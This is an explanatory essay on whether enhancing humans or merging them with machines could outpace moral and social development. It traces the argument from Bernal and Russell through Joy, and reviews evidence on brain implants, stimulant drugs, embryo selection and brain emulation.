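# Could Merging with Machines Outpace Moral and Social Development?

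## The argument, its terms and its origins

Human enhancement is the use of technology to raise people's abilities above what they would otherwise be, rather than to treat illness. Stimulant drugs already do this to a small degree. Gene editing, brain implants and even copying a mind into a computer might one day do much more. For about a century, scientists, philosophers and futurists have worried that such changes could come faster than morals, customs and laws can adjust. The people who change first might leave everyone else behind. They might also cause a catastrophe for everyone, including themselves. The idea that people should merge with artificial intelligence (AI) rather than compete with it has renewed the worry, because its supporters present merging as a way for humans to keep up.

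### Terms

Most academic writing on the subject uses a medical definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) defines an enhancement as a biomedical intervention that improves human form or functioning beyond what a person needs to be healthy. On this definition, whether a technology counts as an enhancement depends on how it is used. The same ankle surgery is a treatment for an injured cyclist and an enhancement for a healthy one. Developers can therefore find a medical use for almost any enhancement and market it as a treatment, so a ban on "enhancement technologies" would cover few technologies.

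The medical definition is too narrow for an argument about merging with machines because it leaves out phones, software and robots. A rival definition, quoted and criticised in a book review published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), includes any change to a person's biology or psychology that improves the chances of a good life. The reviewer objects that this would include nutrition, sports training and academic study. If studying counts as enhancement, almost everyone is already enhanced and there is nothing new to argue about. The argument needs a definition between these two, covering any technical change, whether a device or a drug, that raises a person's abilities above what they would otherwise be and does more than treat an illness. Moderate enhancement stays within or near the present human range, as when a drug gives an average person a very good memory,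 while radical enhancement goes far beyond it.

Merging means joining a human mind so closely to machines that the two work as one system. The mildest form is everyday reliance on software. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Merge* (2017) that phones and search engines had already started the process. Whether this changes the person or just gives them a good tool depends partly on a dispute in the philosophy of mind. According to the extended mind thesis, a notebook or program someone constantly relies on can be part of that person's mind. *AI as IA* (2025), a survey of ways to augment the intellect with AI, distinguishes full enhancement from using AI as a tool. It finds tool use more open to the objection that it lets the mind waste away, but says this may depend on whether the extended mind thesis is right.

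Brain-computer interfaces are further along the scale. They link the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals to it. Pew Research Center's *Human Enhancement* describes one from 2016, in which a chip in a paralysed man's brain sent signals to a sleeve on his arm so that he could pick up a glass, swipe a credit card and play a video game. This was treatment, but it would be enhancement if a healthy person used such a link to do what no unaided person can. The extreme case is whole brain emulation, or uploading, a proposed computer copy of a particular brain that would think as that brain does.

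The unenhanced are people who have no significant enhancement, by choice or for lack of access. "Significant" is vague. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Pew Research Center quotes, expects a continuum of people with different modifications, overlapping with those who have none. If so, there may be no clear line between the enhanced and the unenhanced. It is also easy to switch technologies without noticing, citing phones to show that merging is already under way and mind uploading to show that it will split humanity. An argument that needs both claims has to apply them to the same technology.

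### Six steps and three conclusions

Few authors lay the whole argument out in order. Assembled from its parts, it goes like this:

1. Enhancement can raise human ability greatly.
2. It can do so faster than values, norms and law adapt.
3. Greater ability without matching morals raises the risk of a catastrophe for everyone.
4. Those who enhance early gain a lead, and the lead grows.
5. The unenhanced lose security, standing or influence.
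6. People may therefore lose control of the outcome, even if no machine rebels.

The claim about pace in step 2 could fail if enhancement turns out to be slow or if institutions turn out to be quicker than they look. The growing lead in step 4 requires an advantage that compounds. *Yes, we can! But should we?* (2026), which argues in favour of enhancement, describes how one might arise. People who can learn and explore better may find better ways to enlarge those same abilities, so that development becomes cumulative, perhaps exponential. The paper presents this as a hope for human beings generally, but it becomes a threat if some people start much earlier than others.

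Three separate conclusions come out of the six steps, and people who disagree about enhancement often have different ones in mind.

Danger to all rests on steps 1 to 3 and does not require a gap between people. Suppose everyone on Earth received the same radical enhancement on the same day, so that nobody fell behind. If one person in ten million would release a plague given the ability, a world of eight billion contains 800 such people, and the enhancement would give all of them that ability.

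The claim that enhancement endangers the unenhanced depends on steps 1, 4 and 5. The unenhanced could be harmed even without a catastrophe, if the enhanced are careful and stable but not much interested in anyone else. Francis Fukuyama's fear that enhancement would end the natural equality behind equal citizenship concerns this kind of harm. Slow-moving law makes the harm more likely but isn't necessary for it, since law that adapts quickly can favour the people who write it.

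Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop the technology that shapes their future. A society could be safe, rich and fairly equal and still lose control in this sense. Competition may be enough to cause it, even if nobody wants it. Even *Yes, we can! But should we?* concedes that competitive pressure will make it difficult to preserve a meaningful choice about whether to enhance. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, went further, arguing that if every government on Earth were in deadly fear of superhuman intelligence, the economic and military advantages of each advance would still drive work towards it.

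How well step 6 follows from the other steps depends on who "people" are. If a small group counts, step 6 may not follow, because an enhanced elite could firmly control the technology while everyone else fares badly. If "people" means humanity at large, the inference is much safer but adds less, because the loss of influence in step 5 is already most of what step 6 asserts.

The remedies also conflict. Making enhancement available to everyone would address the fear of a class left behind, but would give more people dangerous abilities. Restricting it to a small vetted group might lower the risk of catastrophe, but would create the kind of elite that the unenhanced have reason to fear.

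### Bernal's divided humanity

The oldest part of the argument is the claim that human power has grown faster than human character. The philosopher Bertrand Russell (1924) made this claim in *Icarus or The Future of Science*, a reply to a hopeful book by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. Russell compared human instincts of power and rivalry to the appetite of domestic dogs, which overeat whenever they can because they descend from wolves, who need a fierce hunger to find scarce food. He thought science had suddenly changed people's circumstances but not their instincts, and that the result was too much fighting. He jokingly suggested that, if kindness depends on the glands, physiologists could kidnap the world's rulers and inject them with benevolence, but he noted that the physiologists would already have to be benevolent to do this. That difficulty remains for anyone who, like the philosophers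 Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, wants to improve people's morals by biomedical means.

Five years later, in 1929, the crystallographer J. D. Bernal published *The World, the Flesh & the Devil*, which contains nearly everything in the modern idea of merging except the computer. Bernal imagined a person living 60 to 120 years in an ordinary body, with time for dancing, poetry and love-making. Surgeons would then move the brain into a short cylinder with an artificial blood supply and attach its nerves to instruments, including eyes for infra-red and X-rays, an organ for radio waves and a set of mechanical limbs. Because nerve signals are electrical, a nerve could also connect one brain to another. A group of linked brains would share memories and outlive its individual members, and in time synthetic parts would replace brain cells. Bernal plainly thought this the right direction, writing,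 "Normal man is an evolutionary dead end," but asked readers to take the account as a fable.

This is step 1 in its most radical form. Bernal also described the mismatch of speeds in step 2. He argued that such changes would come more and more often, and that the faster they came, the less the individual mind could adapt and the more violently it would react. The changes would also give more and more power to the groups bringing them about. The outcome therefore depends on a race between public revulsion and the power of the "mechanists", who had always won up to 1929. Bernal did not expect wisdom to bring safety, because people would alter their bodies before they understood the effects on their minds, and wiser beings would know more, want more and therefore dare more. This is bleaker than the usual version of step 3, in which better morals would at least help.

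Bernal's most original contribution is an account of how the human race might split. He argued that past elites never became separate species because they differed only superficially from everyone else and were not improving themselves in a way that increased the distance, so either they fell or their advantages spread. An elite of scientists who rebuilt their own bodies would differ on both counts. Bernal thought perhaps a tenth of the population would take this path. The rest, with peace, plenty and freedom, might be content to leave them alone, and by the time the majority saw that something terrifying had happened, it would be too late to act. On this account, the lead in step 4 becomes permanent only if it is hard to copy and the leaders keep improving themselves.

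Bernal describes two endings, both versions of step 5. In one, there is no room for both kinds of human, and the better organised reduce the numbers of the others until they are no longer an inconvenience. In the other, the altered branch moves into space and leaves the Earth to the old humanity as "a human zoo", managed so intelligently that its inhabitants never suspect they are being observed. The zoo is the more instructive case because its inhabitants may be perfectly comfortable yet have lost their standing and any influence over their own future, which a measure of welfare alone would miss.

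Bernal gave the whole scheme about an even chance, without explaining how he reached that figure, and saw two forces working against a split. Science depends on the wider population for labour, money and talented recruits, and scientists feel part of humanity and would be shocked at the thought of abandoning it. Bernal expected both forces to weaken. He predicted that scientific institutions would gain their independence under a mature Soviet state, because a capitalist state was unlikely to let a scientific corporation grow so rich and powerful. That forecast has not held up. Bernal also gave too little weight to science's dependence on outsiders, since an elite that needs everyone else's work and children has a selfish reason to keep them educated and stay on good terms with them.

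### Joy's warning

By the 1990s the argument had extended to computers. Vinge had hoped that amplifying human minds by linking them closely to machines would be a safer route to superhuman intelligence than building AI, but he came to doubt it. He wrote that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite", because humans carry millions of years of evolutionary baggage that makes them treat competition as deadly. He thought a mind built from scratch might be gentler.

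Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought these worries to a wide public. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traced them to a conversation in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that people would become robots or fuse with them. His central argument, however, was about weapons. Building a nuclear bomb takes rare materials and closely guarded information, but genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics need neither. Their products might also copy themselves, so one malicious or careless group could do unlimited damage. Joy called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He also argued that humanity had not gained enough collective wisdom over the past few thousand years and was entering the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes".

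So Joy supplied the modern form of step 3, danger to all, and a reason to believe in the mismatch of speeds. But his argument doesn't require anyone to be enhanced, since an ordinary biologist with a good laboratory could pose the danger. To extend the argument to enhancement, one has to add the premise that enhanced minds would find such weapons easier to invent or use. That premise is plausible, but Joy did not argue for it.

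Joy used the atomic bomb project as a historical example of loss of control. Physicists began the project for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first, and carried on after Germany's defeat. Joy thought they most likely continued because of momentum, with the first test so close. This is a fair example of step 6, since the scientists understood the bomb well and it had no will of its own. But it is a single wartime case, and Joy also gave a counterexample, the American decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally. Joy wanted a similar renunciation of the most dangerous new research.

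The essay has much less on inequality. In one sentence, Joy warned that re-engineering people into separate and unequal species would threaten the idea of equality on which democracy rests. A long quotation from Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, covers the subject more fully. Joy had found it in a book by Kurzweil, and saw some merit in the reasoning despite considering Kaczynski criminally insane. Kaczynski described two scenarios. In the first, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better, until society is too complex to run without them and switching them off would be suicide. In the second, a small elite keeps control of the machines and nobody needs human labour any more, so the elite may kill the masses, let them dwindle, or look after them like domestic animals. The last option resembles Bernal's zoo. Bernal had thought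 the elite's need for everybody else was a weighty obstacle, but Kaczynski's premise about labour removes it.

When Joy put these fears to Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers, Hillis replied that humans and robots would merge gradually and people would get used to it. Joy reports this answer without rebutting it. It is relevant to step 2, because slow change gives institutions time to adapt, but people can get used to a change without steering it. Brown and Duguid, two writers on technology and society, replied to Joy by recalling the 1950s, when enthusiasts promised a nuclear plant in every home and pessimists foresaw nuclear apocalypse. Their comparison is a good reason to doubt confident timetables, including Joy's. His essay said that molecular "assemblers", machines that would build things atom by atom, were quite likely within twenty years, and none existed by 2020. The comparison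 is a weaker reason to doubt the danger itself, since a disaster that has not happened may still have been close.

A more direct challenge comes from the sociologist James Hughes (2018). In *Human augmentation and the age of the transhuman*, he expects augmentation to bring as much social change in the coming decades as earlier centuries saw. He nevertheless judges that the problems so far look manageable with existing institutions, though he allows that more radical merging might one day need entirely new ones. On that view, fast change alone does not establish step 2. Its defenders also have to show which institutions would fail to adapt, and at what level of enhancement.

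## How far and how fast people can be enhanced

The first step of the argument is that enhancement can greatly raise human ability. The four routes that get the most attention are brain-computer interfaces, drugs, the selection or editing of embryos, and whole brain emulation. The evidence for them is very uneven. Researchers have repeatedly measured small effects from drugs. Emulation might have enormous effects, but it has had none so far. For each route, the most important quantities are the largest gain measured in healthy people and the time between invention and effect.

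### How a brain implant works

A brain-computer interface uses the brain activity that occurs when a person tries to move, even if the muscles do not respond. After a spinal injury, or in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles, the motor cortex often still produces commands that do not reach the muscles. Surgeons place electrodes there, close enough to neurons to pick up their electrical pulses. A program called a decoder is trained on recordings of the person attempting known words or movements, and learns which patterns of pulses go with which intention.

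*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-documented case, a 45-year-old man with ALS who was followed for nearly two years. He has four 64-electrode grids in the part of the motor cortex that controls speech. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network uses the latest brain activity to estimate how likely each English speech sound is. A language model then picks the most probable sequence of words from a vocabulary of more than 125,000. Other decoders turn imagined hand movements into cursor motion and clicks.

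With this system he produced almost two million words at an average of 56 a minute, used it at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present, and kept a full-time job. Mouthing words was faster than trying to voice them, but less accurate. When Card and colleagues asked him to repeat sentences from a screen, the decoder got over 99% of words right at about 31 words a minute when he tried to voice them, and 96.5% right at about 50 words a minute when he only mouthed them. Judging strictly, he rated 53% of sentences in everyday use as exactly right without any correction.

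Neuralink, the company Elon Musk founded in 2016, uses a different design. Fortune (2024) describes a device the size of a quarter, with over 1,000 electrodes on filaments thinner than a hair. Ashlee Vance's profile for *LIFE* magazine recounts how a surgeon removes a circle of skull and a robot sews the threads into the cortex. In October 2026 the company announced that one participant in its speech trial had reached 75 words a minute in the first week of use. *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that 5.8% of the words were wrong. These figures come from a single person on an unspecified task.

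People with paralysis can also type by attempting finger movements on an imaginary keyboard. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports a top speed of 22 words a minute, with 1.6% of words wrong. Blackwell (2026) compares this with 27.3 words a minute for able-bodied people of the same age typing on a smartphone. Ordinary conversation runs at roughly 150 words a minute, about twice the speed of even the fastest of these implants.

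### Restoring an ability and exceeding one

Communicating at 56 words a minute changes the life of a man who can no longer speak intelligibly, but it would be a large step down for somebody who can talk. All the participants in these trials had lost an ability, and the trials measured how much of it came back. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists studies for people with quadriplegia, severe speech impairment and, in an upcoming trial, severe vision impairment, but none for healthy people. So nobody has measured how much an implant can enhance a healthy person.

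Cursor control comes closest to being an exception. Researchers usually score it in bits per second, using a task in which the person selects the highlighted square on a grid. A common formula is

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) ÷ seconds,

where N is the number of squares. On a grid of 900 squares, each correct selection is worth about 9.8 bits. In October 2026 Neuralink reported a record of 11.32 bits per second, which on such a grid would mean slightly more than one correct selection a second. The man in the ALS study managed 2.9, with electrodes in an area that controls speech. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) gives 8 to 10 bits per second as typical for able-bodied people with a mouse.

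So at least one paralysed person now beats typical mouse users at pointing and clicking. The result is narrow, though the person's paralysis is no reason to dismiss it. The Polish technology journalist Łysoń (2026), in *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki*, points out that laboratories use different tasks and scoring methods, and that the figure comes from Neuralink's own technical publication. The new record is 9% higher than the company's previous best of 10.39. A healthy person would need brain surgery to point slightly faster, and can already use a keyboard and voice.

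Much of the recent progress has made implants more convenient to use. The signals an implant records drift over time, so decoders lose accuracy and users have to recalibrate them. Neuralink trained its software on more than 50,000 hours of unlabelled brain recordings. Łysoń reports that this cut calibration for some participants from about ten minutes a day to about ten minutes a week. In one experiment, a decoder still worked about 20 months after its last calibration. But combining data from many participants has not yet improved performance in live use, and a general model of the motor cortex that works in any new brain from the first day is still a hope.

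Adding electrodes is an obvious way to improve implants, but the returns seem to diminish. *Performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in people with implanted brain–computer interfaces* (Hahn and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20 years of recordings from the first 14 participants in BrainGate, a long-running academic trial programme. The typical array gave a signal about one-third as good as that of an able-bodied person using a mouse, and the best three reached 71%. Signal quality rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of electrodes, so going from 10 electrodes to 100 adds about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The study could measure this only up to 192 electrodes, and Neuralink's results suggest that a different design with better software can do well, but these data give little reason to expect a thousand times as many electrodes to give a thousand times the performance.

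The number of people with implants is also small. Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by November, when it won permission to begin a pivotal trial, the large final trial that regulators use to judge a device. That permission doesn't cover selling the device (Silverman, *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). China had approved a commercial implant in March, according to Blackwell. BrainGate's clinical trial began in 2004, by its own timeline, so it has taken 22 years to get from the first of these trials to the verge of ordinary medical use, even for patients with a great deal to gain. Healthy customers would presumably come later, because regulators and surgeons will want much stronger evidence of safety for patients who have nothing wrong with them.

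### The bandwidth argument

Musk expects much higher speeds. In August 2024, he predicted 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a megabit within five years, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. Reaching a megabit per second by 2029 would require a nearly 90,000-fold increase from 11.32 bits per second in less than three years.

In a survey of tasks from typing to memory sports, the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister found that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. This is a strong reason to doubt the assumption behind the forecast, which is that slow fingers and speech hold back a fast brain and a better connection would let out far more thought. Zheng and Meister counted only information that changes the outcome of the task, so hitting a key a little harder adds nothing, because the text stays the same. A skilled typist who produces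 120 words a minute makes about ten keystrokes a second, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. By this measure, the man in the ALS study communicates at about 5 bits per second and a person in ordinary conversation at about 12.

This is also why the cursor record of 11.32 bits per second does not exceed a human speed limit. It measures something rather different from the typist's score, because a grid task gives full credit for every choice among hundreds of squares, while the typist's score subtracts everything a reader could have guessed.

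The figure of 10 bits per second is open to dispute. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reviews such estimates and puts speech at about 35, text at 18 and reading at 28 to 45, with comprehension suffering at higher speeds. The estimates probably vary in part because the methods differ in how much predictability they remove. All of them are in the tens, while the senses take in something like a billion bits per second. Whichever estimate is right, a megabit channel could carry tens of thousands of times more information per second than people are known to produce.

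Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, uses a Rubik's cube to offer an explanation of why such a large brain has such a small output. A skilled solver makes only a few real decisions a second, such as which face to turn or which memorised sequence to start. Each decision sets off a lot of fast, precise activity in the muscles, spinal cord and fingertips, but the solver doesn't choose those details one by one. An implant can take over the execution and make it quicker and more reliable, but it helps much less with the decisions. Once execution takes almost no time or effort, overall speed depends on how quickly the person decides. Zheng and Meister suggested, half-jokingly, that typing through a Neuralink with a huge number of channels might eventually be about as fast as making a phone call.

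All these measurements come from people using ordinary bodies, so there may be a faster stream of plans or meanings inside that the mouth and hands have always held back. Jiang accepts that this is an open empirical question. Prediction could also speed up communication somewhat, since a decoder can guess the rest of a sentence and spare the user from producing it. But as the decoder guesses more, the person chooses less of the message. The brain also activates words a person considers and rejects, and people want to approve what goes out under their name.

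Paradromics' *Think Fast* shows how easily the two kinds of bandwidth are confused. The company, a rival of Neuralink, advertises a rate of over 200 bits per second for its implant. It got this figure by playing sounds to sheep and identifying the sounds from activity in the auditory cortex. The test is good evidence of how much information the hardware can carry, but it doesn't show that a person could compose messages that fast.

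Sending information into the brain has a similar problem, because people already receive far more through their eyes than they can use. On uploading skills, Jiang argues that a recording from one pianist's brain would not fit another's, because a pianist's ability depends on the size and strength of their own hands, the sound they hear as they play, and years of correcting errors. Stimulation might still speed up practice. Jiang leaves open whether purely factual knowledge could be written directly into the brain.

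The 10-bit figure does not apply to a more ambitious kind of merging. An implant might add connections inside the thinking process itself, for instance by linking distant areas of one brain, or two different brains, with electronics faster than nerve fibres. About half of the human brain consists of wiring, which suggests that long-range communication matters a lot for intelligence. But some 200 million fibres join the two hemispheres, while current implants provide fewer than ten thousand connections. A major effect on problem-solving would probably take more than a million. Inserting electrodes also kills nearby neurons, and the damage increases with the number of electrodes. Linking the brain to a computer instead of to more brain tissue raises a further problem, because no one knows what the computer should compute.

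### Neuralink, Merge Labs, Subsense and Kurzweil's cloud

The three companies that talk most openly about enhancement are at very different stages. People already use Neuralink's device every day. The company wants to restore movement, speech and sight first, and eventually to join people with AI. It is also trying to simplify the surgery. In June 2026 it announced that it had inserted the device's threads straight through the intact dura, the tough membrane around the brain, for the first time in its trials.

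Merge Labs is at a much earlier stage. *OpenAI's Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes its mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence" through much higher-bandwidth interfaces that combine biology, devices and AI. Sam Altman, whose 2017 essay gave the idea of merging its popular name, is a co-founder in a personal capacity. The announcement lists respected researchers but includes no measurements.

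Subsense wants to avoid surgery. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) describes how users would inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose. A cap with magnetic coils would control the particles inside the brain to stimulate neurons or read their activity. In September 2026 the company was running experiments on mice and showed visitors a non-working mock-up of the cap. It hopes to start with medical uses and move on to a consumer product.

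Subsense's newest adviser is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose remark about people fusing with robots had alarmed Bill Joy. Kurzweil has forecast that in the 2030s tiny robots will connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles abstract thought, to computers in the cloud, so that people think partly with their own neurons and partly with those computers. He predicts that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a millionfold.

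The forecast depends on three things that do not yet exist: a safe way of reaching millions of neurons, the ability to write to them as well as read from them, and software that extends abstract thought. If the deadline is the end of 2039, developers have 13 years to take the first of these from mice to healthy customers. BrainGate's trial began 22 years ago, and its implants are still experimental. AI may well shorten the design work, as OpenAI expects it to at Merge Labs, but it is less clear that AI can shorten the time needed to observe patients. The main outcome of Neuralink's speech trial, for example, is the harm done by the device or surgery over 12 months, which cannot be measured in less time.

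Brain activity can also be read from outside the skull. Meta recorded nine volunteers for ten hours each with a magnetic scanner while they typed, and trained a model to work out the sentences from the signals. This might one day help patients who can't have surgery. It offers little as enhancement, because the volunteers were already typing the sentences that the model decoded.

### Drugs

Stimulants are the only form of enhancement with many controlled trials in healthy people. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, treats attention disorders by leaving more dopamine and noradrenaline active between neurons. Modafinil helps people with narcolepsy stay awake. Students and professionals take these drugs in the hope of thinking better.

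The average benefit is slight. Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled the trials in 2020 and found that a dose of modafinil improved performance on cognitive tests by 0.12 standard deviations and methylphenidate by 0.21. Someone at the median would move up to about the 55th percentile with modafinil or the 58th with methylphenidate. Methylphenidate had the largest effects, a little over 0.4, on recall and sustained attention. D-amphetamine had no significant effect. Another meta-analysis, by Alexandra Kredlow and colleagues in 2019, found an effect of 0.10 for modafinil.

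Laboratory tests of memory and attention may even overstate the benefits of these drugs. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 volunteers a harder problem, choosing which items to pack into a limited space to get the greatest total value. On stimulants the volunteers worked harder, but the quality of their effort fell. Those who did better than average on a placebo tended to do worse than average on methylphenidate.

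Drugs are the fastest way to enhance any one person, because a pill starts working within hours. Their effect on society has been slow and fairly small. Methylphenidate has been on sale since the 1950s and modafinil since the 1990s, and neither has produced a class of people whom others cannot catch up with. The benefit wears off by the next day, and rivals can take the same pill. A future drug could do more, but evolution has already had a long time to adjust the brain's chemistry. If a simple change made people much cleverer without drawbacks, many people would probably have it already. A large effect is therefore most likely to come from changes whose drawbacks no longer matter, such as a greater need for food.

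### Choosing and editing embryos

In fertility treatment, a couple often has several embryos and can implant only one or two. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and add up thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny statistical link to a trait such as performance on intelligence tests. The result is a polygenic score. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score.

The expected gain over picking an embryo at random follows from a short formula:

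gain in IQ points ≈ 15 × k × √(v ÷ 2).

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and k is how many standard deviations the best available embryo is above the average of the available embryos. The value of k grows slowly with the number of embryos, from about 1.2 for five to 1.5 for ten and 2.5 for a hundred. The variable v is the share of the variation in IQ that the score captures. It is halved because siblings vary genetically only about half as much as the whole population.

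Nearly all the disagreement about embryo selection concerns v and the number of embryos. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated that, once scientists understood the genetics, selection could add at most 4.2 points with the better of two embryos, 11.5 with the best of ten and 24.3 with the best of a thousand. The formula gives these results if v is one half. Five years later Ehud Karavani and colleagues used the scores available at the time, which captured about 5% of the variation, and predicted a gain of about 2.5 points. They also tested the method on height in 28 large families whose children had grown up, and the child with the highest score was the tallest in only 7.

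Scores have since improved. The best public ones capture more than 12% of the variation, which by the formula would yield 5 or 6 points from ten embryos. Companies now sell the service. In recordings the *Guardian* published in 2024, one company, Heliospect Genomics, told prospective customers they could gain more than six points. With ten embryos, that requires a score capturing about 14%, so the claim is optimistic but not absurd. But many couples do not get ten usable embryos, and not every embryo leads to a birth. Part of a score's accuracy among unrelated people also comes from differences in upbringing that correlate with genes, and this part disappears when choosing between siblings. Above all, these gains are only predictions, because no study has followed children selected for intelligence to adulthood.

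Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob concluded in 2018, from data on more than 600,000 people, that each additional year of schooling raises IQ by one to five points. Choosing among ten embryos may therefore raise IQ about as much as a couple of extra years at school. This would still matter if millions of people did it. Raising the average IQ by six points would multiply the proportion of people above 145 by about three and a half, because small changes in an average have large effects at the extremes.

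Shulman and Bostrom also considered a much more powerful technique, iterated embryo selection. A laboratory would grow eggs and sperm from the stem cells of the best embryo, combine them into new embryos, select again and repeat. This could fit many generations into a few years without any children being born in between. Shulman and Bostrom put the upper limit for ten rounds at a gain of 130 IQ points, which is far outside the range where IQ scores are meaningful. Researchers have made working eggs and sperm from mouse stem cells. In humans, the main unsolved problem is resetting the chemical marks on DNA that control when genes switch on, because an embryo with the wrong marks may not develop normally.

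Gene editing is further from any effect on intelligence. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos in which he had altered a single gene to prevent HIV infection. Intelligence involves thousands of genetic variants, and each cut risks damage elsewhere in the genome. Editing adults' brain cells would avoid the wait for a child to grow up, but the editing tool would have to reach billions of cells, and many of the relevant genes have their effect before adulthood.

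All the methods that start from an embryo take decades to affect society. A child conceived in 2027 will turn 20 in 2047, and will probably need another decade to become a leading scientist or politician. Even if iterated selection worked tomorrow, there would be a generation's warning before the first people born through it entered public life. That gives institutions time to respond, though they may not use it.

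### Whole brain emulation

To copy a mind into a computer, researchers would first have to preserve a brain and then destroy it by cutting it into slices 30 to 40 nanometres thick, about two thousand times thinner than a hair. They would image each slice with an electron microscope and trace every neuron and connection through the stack. After working out how each connection behaves, they would run a model of the whole brain and attach it to a real or simulated body.

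Brain mapping has advanced quickly. In 2024 a consortium published the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Other researchers used the map to build a simple simulation that correctly predicted which neurons make the fly feed when it tastes sugar. In the same year a team from Harvard and Google mapped one cubic millimetre of human cortex, less than a millionth of the volume of a whole human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

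A wiring diagram of a brain is not enough to emulate it, however. Since 1986, biologists have had one for the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, but by 2025 no model reproduced everything the worm does. The diagram shows which cells connect, but not how strongly they influence each other or how that influence changes. Scientists understand fairly well what a neuron does within a second. They know much less about the slower chemical changes behind learning and mood, which an emulation would have to reproduce to think as the original person did.

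The broadest recent assessment, the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, divides brain emulation into recording brain activity, mapping structure and building models. Recording is a serious constraint, because modellers need to check their simulations against living brains. The largest recordings in mice cover about a million of some 70 million neurons, and at a low speed. AI already does most of the neuron tracing and may speed up modelling too, so a forecast based only on past progress could underestimate the pace. But nobody has reported a measured gain, and estimates of how long brain emulation will take are still guesses.

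### Which routes could produce a sudden lead

| Route | Largest gain in healthy people | Delay | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain implants | None measured | 22 years from the first BrainGate trial to the verge of routine medical use | Surgical risk, and the slow pace of human decisions |
| Stimulant drugs | About 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations on cognitive tests | Hours | Small, temporary effects |
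| Embryo selection | None measured; predictions of about 2.5 to 6 IQ points | At least 20 years after conception | Weak scores and few embryos |
| Iterated selection or editing | None measured | At least 20 years after the method works | Safe eggs and sperm from stem cells; damage from many edits |
| Whole brain emulation | None measured | Unknown | Scanning a human brain and modelling its slower processes |

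Of these, emulation is the clearest candidate for a sudden lead. Once one emulation worked, its owner could make as many copies as the available computers could run, and run them faster on better computers. A thousand copies running at ten times human speed would do 10,000 years of work in a year, without surgery, pregnancy or childhood. Anyone following the field would see the years of preparation, but the last stage could be very short.

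Implants could also surprise people, though less dramatically, because software can be updated much faster than surgery can be performed. Neuralink has already improved devices in people's heads with a decoder developed after they were implanted. If many healthy people had implants that could both read and write brain signals, an update based on a new discovery might reach all of them in an afternoon. This would require hardware far beyond what exists now, and healthy people would have to want implants before the implants did much for them.

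Drugs and embryo selection are poor candidates. Drugs are too weak and too easy to copy. Children born through embryo selection take too long to grow up, although the advantage could build up over generations in families that keep selecting embryos.

People can also become much more capable by using AI through an ordinary screen. If that counts as merging, step 1 is already true for many tasks, and it became true quickly. But then whoever has the best AI leads, with or without an implant. A keyboard or microphone is already enough to tell a machine what one wants at 10 bits per second, or even at 40.

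## How fast values and institutions change

Step 2 of the argument compares the speed of enhancement with the speed of moral change, and both vary widely. A software update to implants that healthy people already had could enhance them in an afternoon, while enhancement through embryo selection could take several decades. Evolved moral psychology changes over thousands of years, shared values over decades, and law over anything from months to a lifetime. The claim that morality can't keep up with technology therefore means something different for each of these three.

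### Evolved moral psychology

A trait that helped an animal's ancestors can harm the animal if its surroundings change faster than its genes. A taste for sugar was useful when sugar was rare and is harmful now that sugar is cheap. The mismatch hypothesis applies this idea to morals. It holds that human motives evolved in small groups, so people care most about those close to them, punish cheats, distrust strangers and feel little about remote or statistical harms. Russell made the same point in 1924 with his comparison to overeating dogs.

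The modern version adds an account of how such motives arose. Groups whose members helped each other would have beaten groups of selfish individuals, but only if competition between groups was sharp and willingness to cooperate varied more between groups than within them (Segovia-Cuéllar and Del Savio, 2021, *On the use of evolutionary mismatch theories in debating human prosociality*). Punishing people who did not conform would have helped meet the second condition. Under these conditions, generosity towards insiders and hostility towards outsiders could have evolved together. Persson and Savulescu rely on this account when they call humanity "unfit for the future".

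This history limits moral progress only if evolved traits can change no faster than biological evolution. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell reject that assumption in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). Fabiano (2020), in *Technological moral enhancement or traditional moral progress*, explains their reasoning with the example of the heart. One can explain its four chambers by how they evolved from three or by how blood flows through them today, but only the second explanation shows what would happen if a surgeon changed something. Similarly, knowing how a moral disposition evolved does not tell us how far upbringing or culture can change it now. The capacity for language also evolved, but a child's first language depends on who raises the child.

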